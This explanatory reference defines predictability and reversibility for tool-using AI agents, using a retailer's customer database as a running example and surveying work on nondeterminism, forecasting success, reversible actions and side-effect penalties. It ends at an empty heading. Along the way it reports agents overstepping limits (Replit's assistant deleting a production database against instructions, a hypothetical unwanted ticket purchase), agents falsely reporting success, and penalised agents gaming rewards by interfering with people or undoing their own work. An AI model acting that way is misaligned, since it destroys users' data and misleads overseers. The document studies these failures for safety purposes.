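# Predictability and Reversibility in AI Agents: Definitions, Tests and Limits

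## What AI agents do and why their mistakes can be hard to undo

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it take actions over several steps. Depending on the tools, it can run commands on a computer, change entries in a database, send email or spend money. A reader can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent may have deleted a file or paid a bill before anyone notices its mistake. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal et al., 2023), a white paper published by OpenAI, describes a hypothetical user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user finds out too late to get a refund.

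We can ask whether an action like that was predictable and whether it is reversible. Predictability is how well a stated observer, with stated information, can say in advance what an agent will do or whether it will succeed. An action is reversible if someone with the authority to restore the relevant earlier state can afterwards do so exactly. The next two sections define both terms formally, but these plain definitions are enough here because most of the difficulty comes from how agents work.

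### The agent loop

The model inside an agent only produces output, which other software acts on. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." A developer's program sends the model the user's request, along with a list of tools and the form of input each tool accepts. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The program runs the operation and sends the result back. The model then uses that result to produce its next reply, and the loop repeats until a reply contains no tool call. A run is one complete attempt at a task, including all its calls and results in order.

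One user request to OpenAI's coding agent Codex might lead to hundreds of tool calls, and Codex appends every result to the text that the model reads next (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). Each request ends with a message to the user, such as "I added the file you asked for." That message is only more text from the same model, and the real output is often whatever changed on the machine along the way.

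The rest of this reference uses the example of an online retailer that keeps its customer records in a live database, meaning the one its website and staff are using right now. Some customers are recorded twice, so an operator asks an agent to remove the duplicates. The agent's first tool call lists the tables and their columns, and its second finds rows that share a name or an email address. These two calls only read data, so the operator could stop the run after them with nothing to undo, but the third call deletes rows.

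### What always rolls back, and what may not

After that third call, the model's context (the text it reads at each step) has grown by one call and one result. The world state (everything outside the model that its actions can change) now contains fewer customer records.

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) base their account of agents on the difference between context and world state. Context is data, so software can always roll it back by removing the last few steps. World state can be rolled back only in part, and how far depends on the action. Creating a file has an exact inverse, which is deleting it. A mistaken email has no exact inverse, but it is compensable if a correction can repair the mistake to an accepted standard at a bounded cost. They list settled payments and the deletion of unique data without a backup as irreversible. They add that a better planner or a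 more capable model does not change whether an action can be undone.

If an agent deletes rows from a database and the operator then removes the deletion from the agent's context, the rows stay deleted, but the agent continues as if the deletion hadn't happened. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe to Resume?* that returning an agent to an earlier point does not reverse its changes to databases, mailboxes and payment systems. The agent may therefore repeat an action that its context no longer records.

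Some products can undo only part of what an agent does. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code describes a rewind menu that can restore the conversation, the code, or both. Rewinding reverses edits that the agent made with its file-editing tools, but not changes it made to files by running shell commands, and usually not edits by other sessions. It also could not restore customer records that a command had deleted from a database. "Rollback" can therefore mean several things. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) distinguishes between reverting an agent's stored facts, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing an effect outside the system, such as a payment or a deletion. Few of the systems it covers offer any rollback, and the ability to undo outside effects is the rarest. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate ordinary software,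 includes an undo screen that marks the steps it cannot restore, so that users don't assume everything has been undone.

An agent could work on a copy of the database, and companies routinely make such copies for testing. But the copy stops matching the live database as soon as the next order comes in, and somebody then has to merge the two. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of several agents working on shared systems, states that production databases cannot be forked at all, which is too strong as a general rule. It proposes instead that each tool register an inverse action before it writes. For a deletion, that means saving the rows first, because the deletion destroys the information needed to restore them.

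### One task, four cases

Suppose the operator gives the agent an exact rule: where two rows have the same email address, keep the older one and mark the newer one as hidden. This version of the task is predictable because anyone can run the same search beforehand and list the rows the agent will hide. It is also reversible because, if the rule turns out to be bad, the operator can clear the marks and bring every customer back.

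If the agent follows the same rule but permanently deletes the newer rows, with no backup, its action is predictable but irreversible. The operator can still list the deletions in advance, but nobody can restore the rows afterwards. This need not be a defect, since a customer who asks a company to erase their data wants the deletion to be permanent.

In another version of the task, the agent again hides rows, but the operator gives it no rule and says only "remove the duplicates". The table has two rows for Maria Lopez, with the same address but different emails. They could be one customer with two accounts, or a mother and daughter. The task is unpredictable because one run hides the second row and another leaves it visible, and nobody can tell beforehand which will happen. It is still reversible, because the operator can unhide any row that was hidden by mistake, though they might spend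 an afternoon checking the results.

The vague request combined with permanent deletion is neither predictable nor reversible. Nobody could list in advance which customer records the agent would delete, and without a log, it may be impossible to identify them afterwards. This is the case to worry about, and deployed agents have come close to it, as when Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database against its instructions.

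The model can be the same in all four cases. In this example, the wording of the request changed how predictable the agent was, and the database's set-up changed whether its work could be reversed. Restoring last night's backup of the whole database brings back the deleted customers but erases today's orders, so it doesn't restore the earlier state exactly. A backup is also of little use to an operator who lacks permission to restore it.

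An agent can be predictable, or its actions reversible, and still do its job badly. An agent that deletes the orders table every time someone asks it to tidy up the customers table is perfectly predictable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures outcome consistency, which is how alike an agent's results are when it repeats the same task. An agent that fails at every attempt gets the same top score as one that always succeeds, while one that succeeds half the time scores zero. The measure is meant to be separate from the success rate, which is useful because an operator who knows that an agent always deletes the wrong table will not run it.

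Reversible mistakes can also cause harm. If the agent hides the records of 4,000 genuine customers on a Friday evening and the operator restores them on Monday, the table is exactly as it was, but those customers couldn't log in all weekend.

### Why the same request gives different runs

Some of the unpredictability comes from randomness added on purpose. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To generate each token, the model computes a score for every candidate. The software then turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, which should make the output repeatable.

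Setting a model's temperature to 0 usually doesn't make it give the same answer to the same request every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) describes a test in which one model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

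The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, adding 0.1 to a 1 followed by twenty zeros and then subtracting the big number gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers, which shifts the last digits of the scores. If two candidate tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one scores highest. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared 32,640 predictions by a small model, made first alone and then in a batch of 32. The top token changed in 62 of them, all among the closest ties. When they repeated the predictions alone, none changed. So the arithmetic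 is repeatable, but the result can depend on the other requests in the batch, which the sender can neither see nor control.

Sixty-two in 32,640 is about one prediction in 500, but an answer contains many predictions, so whole answers differ more often. In the same researchers' test on school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the answers differed somewhere between the two conditions. Extra training reduced that to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that changing the type or number of chips can also alter the output, and recommends storing numbers with more digits.

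A fuller but slower fix is to use arithmetic whose results don't depend on batch size. This made all 1,000 Feynman answers identical, but a separate speed test took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version of this method in the serving program SGLang.

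It hardly matters if a chatbot answers "Queens" instead of "New York City". In an agent, small differences affect tool calls, and the results of those calls affect everything the agent does next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compares two runs of one model on the same programming task at temperature 0. The first 93 tokens were identical, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and succeeded.

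Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models on 19 office tasks, ten times each, at temperature 1. On a scale where 1 means identical, the choice and order of tools scored 0.87 across repeated runs, and the arguments passed to them scored 0.69. The score for arguments was 0.72 for clear requests and 0.52 for vague ones. Yagubyan calls the variation in arguments benign because it did not predict failure. That is believable for these tasks, where two differently worded searches find the same contact. It is much less reassuring when an agent deletes duplicate customers, because the argument determines which ones it removes.

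The environment changes too. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a database that returns its columns in a different order, which is enough to make some agents fail. The environment can also change during a run, leaving an agent with an outdated copy in its context of something it read earlier. Lyu and colleagues recorded a case with two agents on a live cluster of servers. One was replacing a faulty version of some software. Just before the repair, the other read which version was in use, and it then set up a new test service with that version. The repairing agent missed the new service because it had listed the services to fix before that one existed. Both agents reported success, but the new service still had the faulty version, and the next release would send it real traffic.

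The same accident can happen in the customer database. At 10:00 the agent reads that the second Maria Lopez has never ordered anything. At 10:02 she places her first order, and at 10:03 the agent deletes her record. A model that always gives the same output for the same input would also have deleted it, so a repeatable model is not enough to make an agent predictable.

### Gates and monitors

Shavit and colleagues list approval before an action and automatic monitoring as separate practices, and the two practices act at different points in the loop. A runtime gate is software between the agent and its tools that allows, blocks, changes or holds a call before it takes effect. Because the gate acts between the model's request and the call's execution, Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* tells developers who need human approval to run the loop manually.

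A monitor is a system that watches an agent's actions or reasoning and raises an alarm or stops the run. If it detects that an agent is deleting customer records too fast, it might stop the agent after 40 deletions instead of 4,000, but someone still has to restore those 40 records.

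## Formal definitions of predictability

Calling an agent predictable doesn't specify who is predicting, what they predict, what they know beforehand or how to score their predictions. Researchers have specified these in four main ways, and an agent can score well under one definition and badly under another.

| Definition | Who predicts | What they predict | From what information | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
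| Low variation between runs | Anyone with records of earlier runs | Actions, or the states they lead to | Repeated runs of one task | Similarity between runs, or entropy |
| Expected actions | A person watching the agent | Actions | The agent's goal | Distance from what the person expected |
| Foreseeable success | Any chosen person or program | Whether the result will be acceptable | Features of the task, agent and user | Average forecasting error |
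| Self-forecast | The agent | Whether it will succeed | The task and the agent's own context | Calibration and forecasting error |

### Low variation between runs

The simplest approach is to run the agent several times on the same task and compare what it did. Yagubyan treats each run as a list of tool calls and averages a similarity score over all pairs of runs. If the tool names in two runs form the lists $s$ and $s'$, their score is

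$$1-\frac{\text{EditDist}(s,s')}{\max(|s|,|s'|)}$$

where the edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one list into the other. A separate score covers arguments. At each step, it divides the number of argument values that the two runs share by the number of distinct values across both.

Suppose two runs of the customer clean-up both list the tables, search for shared names and hide one row. One run hides row 4127 and the other hides row 4128, which belongs to the other Maria Lopez. The tool names match exactly, so they score 1. At the last step, the runs use three distinct values between them and share only the table name, so the argument score averaged over the three steps is 0.78. The score could be just as low if both runs hid the same row but one searched for "maria lopez" in lower case. The operator therefore can't tell from the score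 whether the difference affects a customer's account.

Yagubyan lines up runs by step number, so one extra call near the start misaligns every later comparison. *GraphACM* (2026) instead merges equivalent states from different runs and compares the agent's actions from each, although someone has to decide which states count as equivalent. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) compares the meaning of actions at points where the runs have the same history. One of the scores in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) is cruder, comparing only the set of action types in each run and ignoring order and repetition. By that score, a run that backs up a row before deleting it is identical to one that deletes the row first, and deleting one row is identical to deleting 4,000.

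Entropy measures variation without comparing pairs of runs. If an agent takes action $a$ with probability $p(a)$, the entropy of its choice is

$$H=-\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$$

bits. An agent that hides the second Maria Lopez in half of its runs has one bit of entropy on that decision. If it hides her nine times out of ten, the figure is 0.47 bits, and if it always does the same thing, the figure is zero. Ten independent coin flips of this kind make ten bits, or 1,024 equally likely versions of the customer table.

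Some researchers train agents to keep entropy low. They use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for its results. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, point out that ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent no reason to be predictable, and that many algorithms deliberately reward random actions to encourage exploration. They look for the policy $\pi$ (the agent's rule for choosing actions) that maximises

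$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t R_t\Big]-k\,\bar h^{\pi}, \qquad \bar h^{\pi}=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}H(X_0,\dots,X_T)$$

The first term is the total reward, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$. The entropy rate $\bar h^\pi$ is the average entropy per step of the states $X_t$ the agent visits, and $k$ sets how much reward to give up for predictability. The paper presents predictability as a useful option, for example for robots that work near people, and doesn't argue that every agent should be predictable.

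The entropy rate is an average per step, which suits a robot that walks all day better than it suits a database agent. If a clean-up takes 200 steps and the only random one is the decision about Maria Lopez, the average is 0.005 bits per step, so the agent appears highly predictable. For training, Jarne Ornia and colleagues replace the entropy rate with a stand-in that counts only the randomness in how the environment responds to each action. They prove that at least one deterministic agent minimises both quantities. But where every action always has the same effect, the stand-in is zero for every agent. A database is close to that, so penalising the stand-in would not discourage an agent from deciding about Maria Lopez at random.

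*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) penalises the entropy of the whole action sequence given the states, $H(a_{1:T-1}\mid z_{1:T})$, where $z_t$ is the agent's internal summary of the state at step $t$. A second model estimates this entropy by predicting each action from the previous action and the states just before and after it. Because the model uses the state after the action, this is closer to hindsight than to a forecast. If row 4128 was visible before a step and hidden after it, anyone can name the action in between, so even the coin-flipping agent would score close to zero. The method makes more sense for the paper's simulated walking robots, where the aim was regular movements that hold up when something disturbs the robot.

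### Matching what an observer expects

Low variation mostly helps people who have seen earlier runs. Someone watching an agent for the first time has to predict its actions from what they think it is trying to do. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, built a definition on this, which Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, extended. A robot's motion is predictable if it matches what an observer would expect, given the robot's goal. They assume that people expect robots to be efficient, and score a motion $\xi$ as

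$$\text{Predictability}(\xi)=\exp(-C[\xi])$$

where $C$ is the motion's cost by the observer's idea of efficiency, such as the length of the path.

Legibility is the reverse inference. A motion is legible if an observer who sees only its beginning can quickly and confidently work out the goal $G$. By Bayes' rule, the observer's belief in each goal is

$$P(G\mid \xi)\propto P(\xi\mid G)\,P(G)$$

When a robot hand reaches for a green object next to a red one, a straight path is predictable, but for the first part of the movement the hand could be going for either object. If the hand swings wide, away from the red object, its target is clear sooner, but someone who knew the target would not have expected that path. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues supported the claim that making a motion predictable can conflict with making its target clear early. Dragan and Srinivasa later limited how far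 the motion could stray from the expected path, because they found that motion beyond a certain level of unpredictability confused people and lowered their confidence in what the robot was doing.

The same conflict can arise in the customer database, where the operator who set the task benefits from predictability and a colleague reading the log benefits from legibility. If cost is the number of tool calls, each unnecessary call multiplies the predictability score by about 0.37. The operator expects the agent's first two calls, which list the tables and search for shared names, but a colleague who has seen only those calls can't tell whether the agent is removing duplicates or preparing a mailing list. Suppose the agent first adds an empty column called "possible_duplicate", which the operator did not expect. If that step has a probability of 0.6 in a clean-up and 0.02 in a mailing-list job,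 seeing it raises the colleague's belief that this is a clean-up from 50% to 97%.

The hard part is finding $C$, the cost function that each observer has in mind. Dragan and Srinivasa call this a key challenge, and they were working with arm movements, where a short path is a decent first guess. Operators may disagree about what a sensible database clean-up looks like. One might expect the agent to export the whole table first, while another would be alarmed if it did.

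### Knowing where the agent will succeed

Most operators don't need to foresee every search. Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, argue that nobody can predict every action of a self-driving car and that passengers only need to know whether it will get them there safely. They propose a research programme called Predictable AI, which aims to forecast a result's validity $V$. Validity can include safety and cost as well as correctness. They define unpredictability as the smallest average error that any forecaster in a chosen family $\mathcal F$ can achieve:

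$$\mathbb{Q}=\min_{\hat p\in\mathcal F}\ \mathbb{E}\big[S(\hat p(V\mid i,s,u),\,v)\big]$$

Here $i$ is the task, $s$ the system, $u$ the user, $\hat p$ the forecast and $v$ the outcome. $S$ is a scoring rule under which a forecaster does best, on average, by giving the true probabilities. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0.

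Suppose an agent processes 100 pairs of customer records. In 60 pairs the records share an email address, and the agent always handles these correctly. In the other 40 they share only a name, and the agent is right half the time, so its overall success rate is 80%. A forecaster who knows only that rate will predict an 80% chance of success every time and get an average Brier score of 0.16. A forecaster who checks the emails will predict 100% for the pairs that share one and 50% for the rest, and score 0.10. The agent is the same in both cases, so its unpredictability depends partly on which forecasters we allow.

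This is why Zhou and colleagues would accept an imperfect system. They describe six driving systems that each succeed 62.5% of the time. For some, you can tell which journeys will go well just from how winding the road is or how thick the fog is, but for others there is no simple pattern. The paper calls the set of conditions in which a system can be expected to work its validity envelope. Formally, this is the largest set of cases where expected validity is at least $\omega$ and the average forecasting error is at most $\sigma$. Our operator would let the agent handle the pairs with matching emails and send the rest to a person.

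Because that definition uses averages, easy cases can offset guesses. If the operator requires 95% success and an error of at most 0.05, the largest qualifying set contains all 60 email matches plus six of the name-only pairs, which could include Maria Lopez. Applying a threshold to each case separately, which Zhou and colleagues also describe, would be safer. A requirement of 90% for each pair would exclude all 40 doubtful ones. Even a very low threshold can help. In a data-formatting task with GPT-3 models, refusing cases with a forecast below 1% avoided 46% of failures and lost 1.5% of correct answers.

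Predictability also depends heavily on what counts as valid. If the operator accepts any clean-up that leaves no duplicates, an agent that deletes every row in the table counts as both valid and perfectly predictable.

### The agent's own forecast

An agent can also forecast its own success before it starts. It is calibrated if

$$P(\text{success}\mid\text{forecast}=f)=f$$

for every forecast $f$ that it gives, so that 70% of the tasks it rates at 70% succeed. Calibration is easier to achieve than it sounds. In the example above, an agent that says "80%" for every pair is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts are useless for deciding which pairs to send to a person. Saying 100% for matching emails and 50% for matching names is also calibrated, and much more helpful. The Brier score does distinguish between these agents, at 0.16 and 0.10.

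Zhou and colleagues mostly prefer an outside forecaster, which they call an assessor. An assessor can learn from other systems' failures on similar tasks, whereas an agent has only its own training data. A language model's confidence is often expressed as probabilities for single tokens, which poorly predict success on a long task and are available only after the model runs. Training one system both to do a task and to forecast its own success may also make it worse at one of the two. Still, in the data-formatting task, the GPT-3 models' own estimates were slightly more accurate than the assessor's.

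Another option is to infer confidence from behaviour. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* tests scores of this kind, including the share of repeated runs whose first action matches the original run's. This score uses consistency to predict success, so it will fail badly for an agent that makes the same mistake every time.

### Where the definitions disagree

An agent can be random and well calibrated. Suppose it chooses at random which records to merge when only the names match, gives itself a 70% chance of being right beforehand, and is right 70% of the time. Nobody can improve on that forecast for a single pair. Zhou and colleagues work through the same case with a biased coin, where the best possible Brier score is $0.7\times0.3^2+0.3\times0.7^2=0.21$ rather than zero. The operator can't be sure whether the agent will be right about Maria Lopez, but over 10,000 independent pairs can expect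 close to 3,000 errors and hire enough people to check them.

An agent can also be deterministic and still be unpredictable to its user. For example, an agent might keep the older record if the request ends with a full stop and the newer one if it doesn't. Repeating the same request always gives the same result, so the entropy is zero. But to an operator who hasn't noticed the effect of the full stop, the agent seems to change its policy from one day to the next. An engineer with a copy of the agent and the exact request could predict the result by running the copy on that request.

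An agent's success can be unpredictable even when its actions are predictable. If an agent always keeps the older of two records with the same name and hides the newer one, the operator can list every row it will hide. But whether it is right to hide one of two records named Maria Lopez depends on whether they describe the same person, which is the problem the operator wanted the agent to solve. Zhou and colleagues make this point with a classifier that sends every customer complaint to the same department. Its behaviour is trivial to predict, but to predict its mistakes you have to classify the complaints yourself.

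### Predicting behaviour in a new setting

Past runs are a good basis for forecasts only while conditions stay similar. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out what an observer can conclude about an agent's choices when conditions change. Their assumptions are generous to the observer:

- The agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chose whichever decision has the highest expected utility in that model.
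- The observer can measure that utility, and has data on the outcomes of every available decision.
- The agent is "grounded", meaning that its model gives the right probabilities for the effects of each decision in the familiar setting.

An agent is weakly predictable in the new setting if the data rule out at least one decision, whichever of the possible models the agent has. It is strongly predictable if they rule out all but one.

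Even with these assumptions, the data may not rule out any of the AI's possible choices. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. A second drug now holds every patient's blood pressure at a level that only 40% of them had before. Within that 40%, everyone did well on B and half did well on A. The data don't show how the other 60% would do at that level. The AI might believe that B will work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and A for anywhere from 20% to 80%. These ranges overlap, so it might prefer either treatment. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit the old data exactly. In one, B works for 80% of patients and A for 20%, while in the other, B works for 40% and A for 80%. An observer can't tell which model the AI has until it chooses a treatment for the new patients.

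Their general theorem allows for extra information about each case. Without any, and with outcomes that are either good ($Y=1$) or bad, it reduces to a simple rule. When a change fixes some condition at $z$, the observer can rule out decision $d^*$ exactly when some other decision $d$ satisfies

$$P_d(z,Y{=}1)\;>\;P_{d^*}(z,Y{=}1)+1-P_{d^*}(z)$$

where $P_d$ is the probability in the old data under decision $d$. The left side is the worst that $d$ could do in the new setting, and the right side is the best that $d^*$ could do.

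Suppose the retailer is about to switch off its database backups, and the operator wants to know whether the agent will still delete rows instead of hiding them. If 10% of the tables in the old logs had no backup, the operator can't rule out deletion, even if deleting went badly on every one of those tables. Those tables may have been unusual, and nobody knows what the agent's model would predict for the other 90% without backups. Suppose instead that 80% of the tables had no backup, that tables with no backup where hiding worked made up 76% of all tables, and that those where deleting worked made up 8%. Then, with backups off, hiding will work at least 76% of the time and deleting at most 28%, so a grounded agent will not delete. In this simple version, the rule can exclude a decision only if the new condition already held in more than half of the old cases, so it doesn't help with rare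 conditions.

The operator can predict less if the agent learns that something about the backups will change, but not what. Bellot and colleagues prove that the old data then rule out no decision. Data from several settings and knowledge of causes narrow the range. If the operator knew that tables without backups were otherwise like the rest, the existing 10% would be much more informative.

Relaxing the assumptions makes prediction harder. In the medical example, the AI's estimate of B's advantage over A could lie anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. When Bellot and colleagues allow the AI's model to be slightly wrong about the familiar setting, that range widens to between −0.55 and 0.88. They also consider an agent that has learned to pursue a proxy for the intended goal. If the proxy is closely tied to the goal, some limits on the agent's behaviour still hold, but if the observer knows nothing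 about the connection, past behaviour puts no limit on what the agent will prefer.

A theorem by Richens and Everitt, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains for mathematicians, gives more support to varied tests. If an agent is told how its environment has changed and still makes the best decision across a wide enough range of changes, an observer who knows its utility can recover the part of its causal model that matters for that utility. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends a related result to agents that act at random, although the recovered model is less accurate. These theorems assume a very competent agent. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that when an agent is not competent at the goals in question, an observer can construct a model that explains its behaviour but is wrong about the real environment.

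All these limits apply to someone who has only records of past behaviour. If the operator can copy the database, switch off the copy's backups and run the agent there, they can see whether it deletes rows. They still can't be sure the agent will do the same on the live database.

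## Formal definitions of reversibility

If an action $a$ turns one world state into another, its inverse $a^{-1}$ turns the new state back into the old one. Zhai and colleagues use this as their definition of a reversible action:

$$\text{exec}(a^{-1})\circ\text{exec}(a)\equiv\text{id}$$

Here $\text{exec}(a)$ is the effect of $a$ on the world state, the circle means the right-hand action happens first, and $\text{id}$ leaves the state unchanged. In one of their examples, unsetting a flag undoes setting it.

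The flag example doesn't quite fit the definition. Suppose the agent sets the "hidden" flag on row 4128, which a colleague had already hidden. The action changes nothing, but if the operator then "undoes" it by clearing the flag, the row becomes visible. Setting the flag produces the same state whether the row was visible or hidden before, so no single action can always restore the earlier state. To undo it reliably, the operator needs to know the flag's earlier value, which the tool could have saved.

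### A path back

Planning is the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Researchers in this field allow an undo to take several steps, and they state which starting states it has to work for. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, describe a state $s$ as the set of facts that are true in it. An action has preconditions, facts that it adds and facts that it deletes, so taking it leads to the state

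$$a[s]=(s\setminus \text{del}(a))\cup \text{add}(a)$$

Given a set of states $S$, the action is uniformly $S$-reversible if there is one fixed sequence of actions $\pi$, called a reverse plan, such that

$$\pi[a[s]]=s$$

for every state $s$ in $S$ where the agent can take the action.

One of their toy examples has a single fact and two actions. One action deletes the fact and can be taken only when the fact is true, while the other adds the fact and has no precondition. Suppose the fact is "row 4128 is visible". Hiding the row is then reversible from every state, because the agent can hide it only if it is visible, and showing it restores that state. Showing the row is not reversible from every state, because it may have been visible already. It becomes reversible if $S$ contains only states where the row is hidden. So a "hide" command that fails on rows already hidden is easier to undo than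 one that succeeds on them.

The set $S$ can contain every conceivable state, only the states reachable from the actual starting point, or only the states that satisfy some formula. For example, deleting row 4128 is not reversible if $S$ contains every conceivable state, but it can be if $S$ contains only states that satisfy the formula "the backup holds a copy of row 4128".

Deciding whether an action has even a reasonably short reverse plan is NP-complete when $S$ contains all states, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem is probably harder still when a formula specifies the states in $S$. The definition also assumes that the list of facts is complete, that every action's effects are certain and that nobody else changes anything. The last two assumptions don't hold in the retailer's live database, where a restore command can fail and customers keep placing orders.

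### The probability of getting back

Reinforcement learning researchers treat reversibility as a matter of degree. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021) defines it as the best achievable probability of returning to the earlier state, which we can write as

$$\phi_K(s,a)=\sup_{\pi}\,P_\pi(\text{return to } s \text{ within } K \text{ steps}\mid s,a)$$

where $\pi$ is now a policy rather than a fixed sequence. A value of 1 means that some policy can get back with certainty, or come as close to certainty as you like. A value of 0 means that none has any chance. Other versions drop the limit of $K$ steps or fix the policy. Fixing the policy can matter a lot, because a database administrator may be able to restore a row that the agent cannot.

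Nobody can try every policy, so the paper estimates reversibility from the order of events. It trains a model to put pairs of events in chronological order. If two events always occur in the same order, an irreversible step probably separates them, as with an intact vase and a broken one. But if nobody at the retailer has ever needed to unhide a customer, "visible" will always come before "hidden" in the logs, and the method would wrongly rate hiding as irreversible. *Learning to Undo* (2025) also objects that the method uses a fixed time window, so it can miss long return paths, and that it applies a single threshold to every situation, which someone has to retune for each environment.

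Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, train a second policy whose job is to reset the environment after each attempt at a task. If this reset policy earns a reward of 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, then its value $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$ estimates the probability that a reset will succeed after action $a$. The agent may take the action only if

$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)>Q_{\min}$$

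and otherwise the reset policy takes over. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced the number of manual resets by 78%.

This value measures what one trained policy can do, which may be much less than what is possible. Eysenbach and colleagues say it is difficult to tell whether any policy could reset from a given state, so they treat a state as irreversible after $N$ failed attempts. Some states that fail this test will be recoverable by other means. A reset also counts as successful if it reaches any typical starting state, even one that differs from the state before the action. That is enough for a fallen walking robot, which only has to stand up again. It is not enough for the retailer, because last month's customer table would count as a typical state but would lack every change made since.

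Small chances of failure also add up. If the operator can restore each deleted row with 99.9% probability, and failures are independent, the chance of restoring all 4,000 deleted rows is $0.999^{4000}$, or less than 2%.

### States that stay reachable

The chance of returning to one earlier state doesn't measure how much the agent has destroyed. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, study how to discourage an agent from doing unnecessary damage. They define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

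$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\gamma_r^{\,N}\big]$$

$N$ counts the steps from $x$ to $y$ under policy $\pi$. If the discount factor $\gamma_r$ is 1, reachability is the highest probability of ever getting from $x$ to $y$. If $\gamma_r$ is below 1, distant states count as less reachable.

The obvious penalty is $1-R(s_t;s_0)$, which is large when the agent can't easily return from its current state $s_t$ to the starting state $s_0$. Without discounting, it reaches its maximum of 1 after a single irreversible action, so once the agent has broken one vase, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid breaking others. The same problem arises when the task requires an irreversible step. A robot that makes an omelette has to break eggs, and after that the penalty can't discourage it from breaking the plates.

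The penalty can also make an agent interfere with other people. In one test environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, who then eats it. The agent earns a reward only for reaching a goal square, which it can do just as quickly without touching the dish. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, reports that an agent with a penalty for losing access to the starting state took the sushi off the belt. Nobody can restore the starting state once the customer has eaten, so the agent could avoid the penalty by keeping the customer from eating.

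In a revised version of the experiment, the agent with the same penalty left the sushi alone, but only because the starting state had become unreachable whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and had no influence. More sensitive penalties still made the agent take the sushi if they compared the current state with the starting state. All the penalties gave good results when they compared it with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. Similarly, an agent in the retailer's database that loses reward whenever the original table becomes unrecoverable could avoid the loss by locking out the colleague who erases customers' data at their request.

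Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability instead, which compares access to all states, not only one:

$$d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\;R(b;x_i)-R(s_t;x_i)\big)$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are all the possible states, $s_t$ is the current state, and $b$ is the baseline state used for comparison. If there is no discounting and actions are deterministic, the penalty is the share of all states that can be reached from $b$ but not from $s_t$.

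Suppose an agent can delete rows from a table of ten customers but cannot recreate them. Each row can be present or absent, so there are 1,024 possible tables, all reachable from the full one. Deleting one row makes half of them unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Deleting two rows gives 0.75, and deleting all ten gives 0.999. Unlike plain unreachability, this penalty grows with the damage. But the first deletion adds 0.5 and the tenth only about 0.001, so an agent that has already deleted nine rows has little reason to keep the last one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care about, which could help if someone can supply the weights.

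Choosing the baseline is difficult too. In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so under some versions of the penalty the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removes this incentive, but the penalty can then miss side effects when doing nothing is dangerous. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so the penalty can't discourage it from spilling coffee in the car. Computing relative reachability exactly also requires comparing every pair of states, which is impractical for anything much larger than these grid worlds.

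### Compensation

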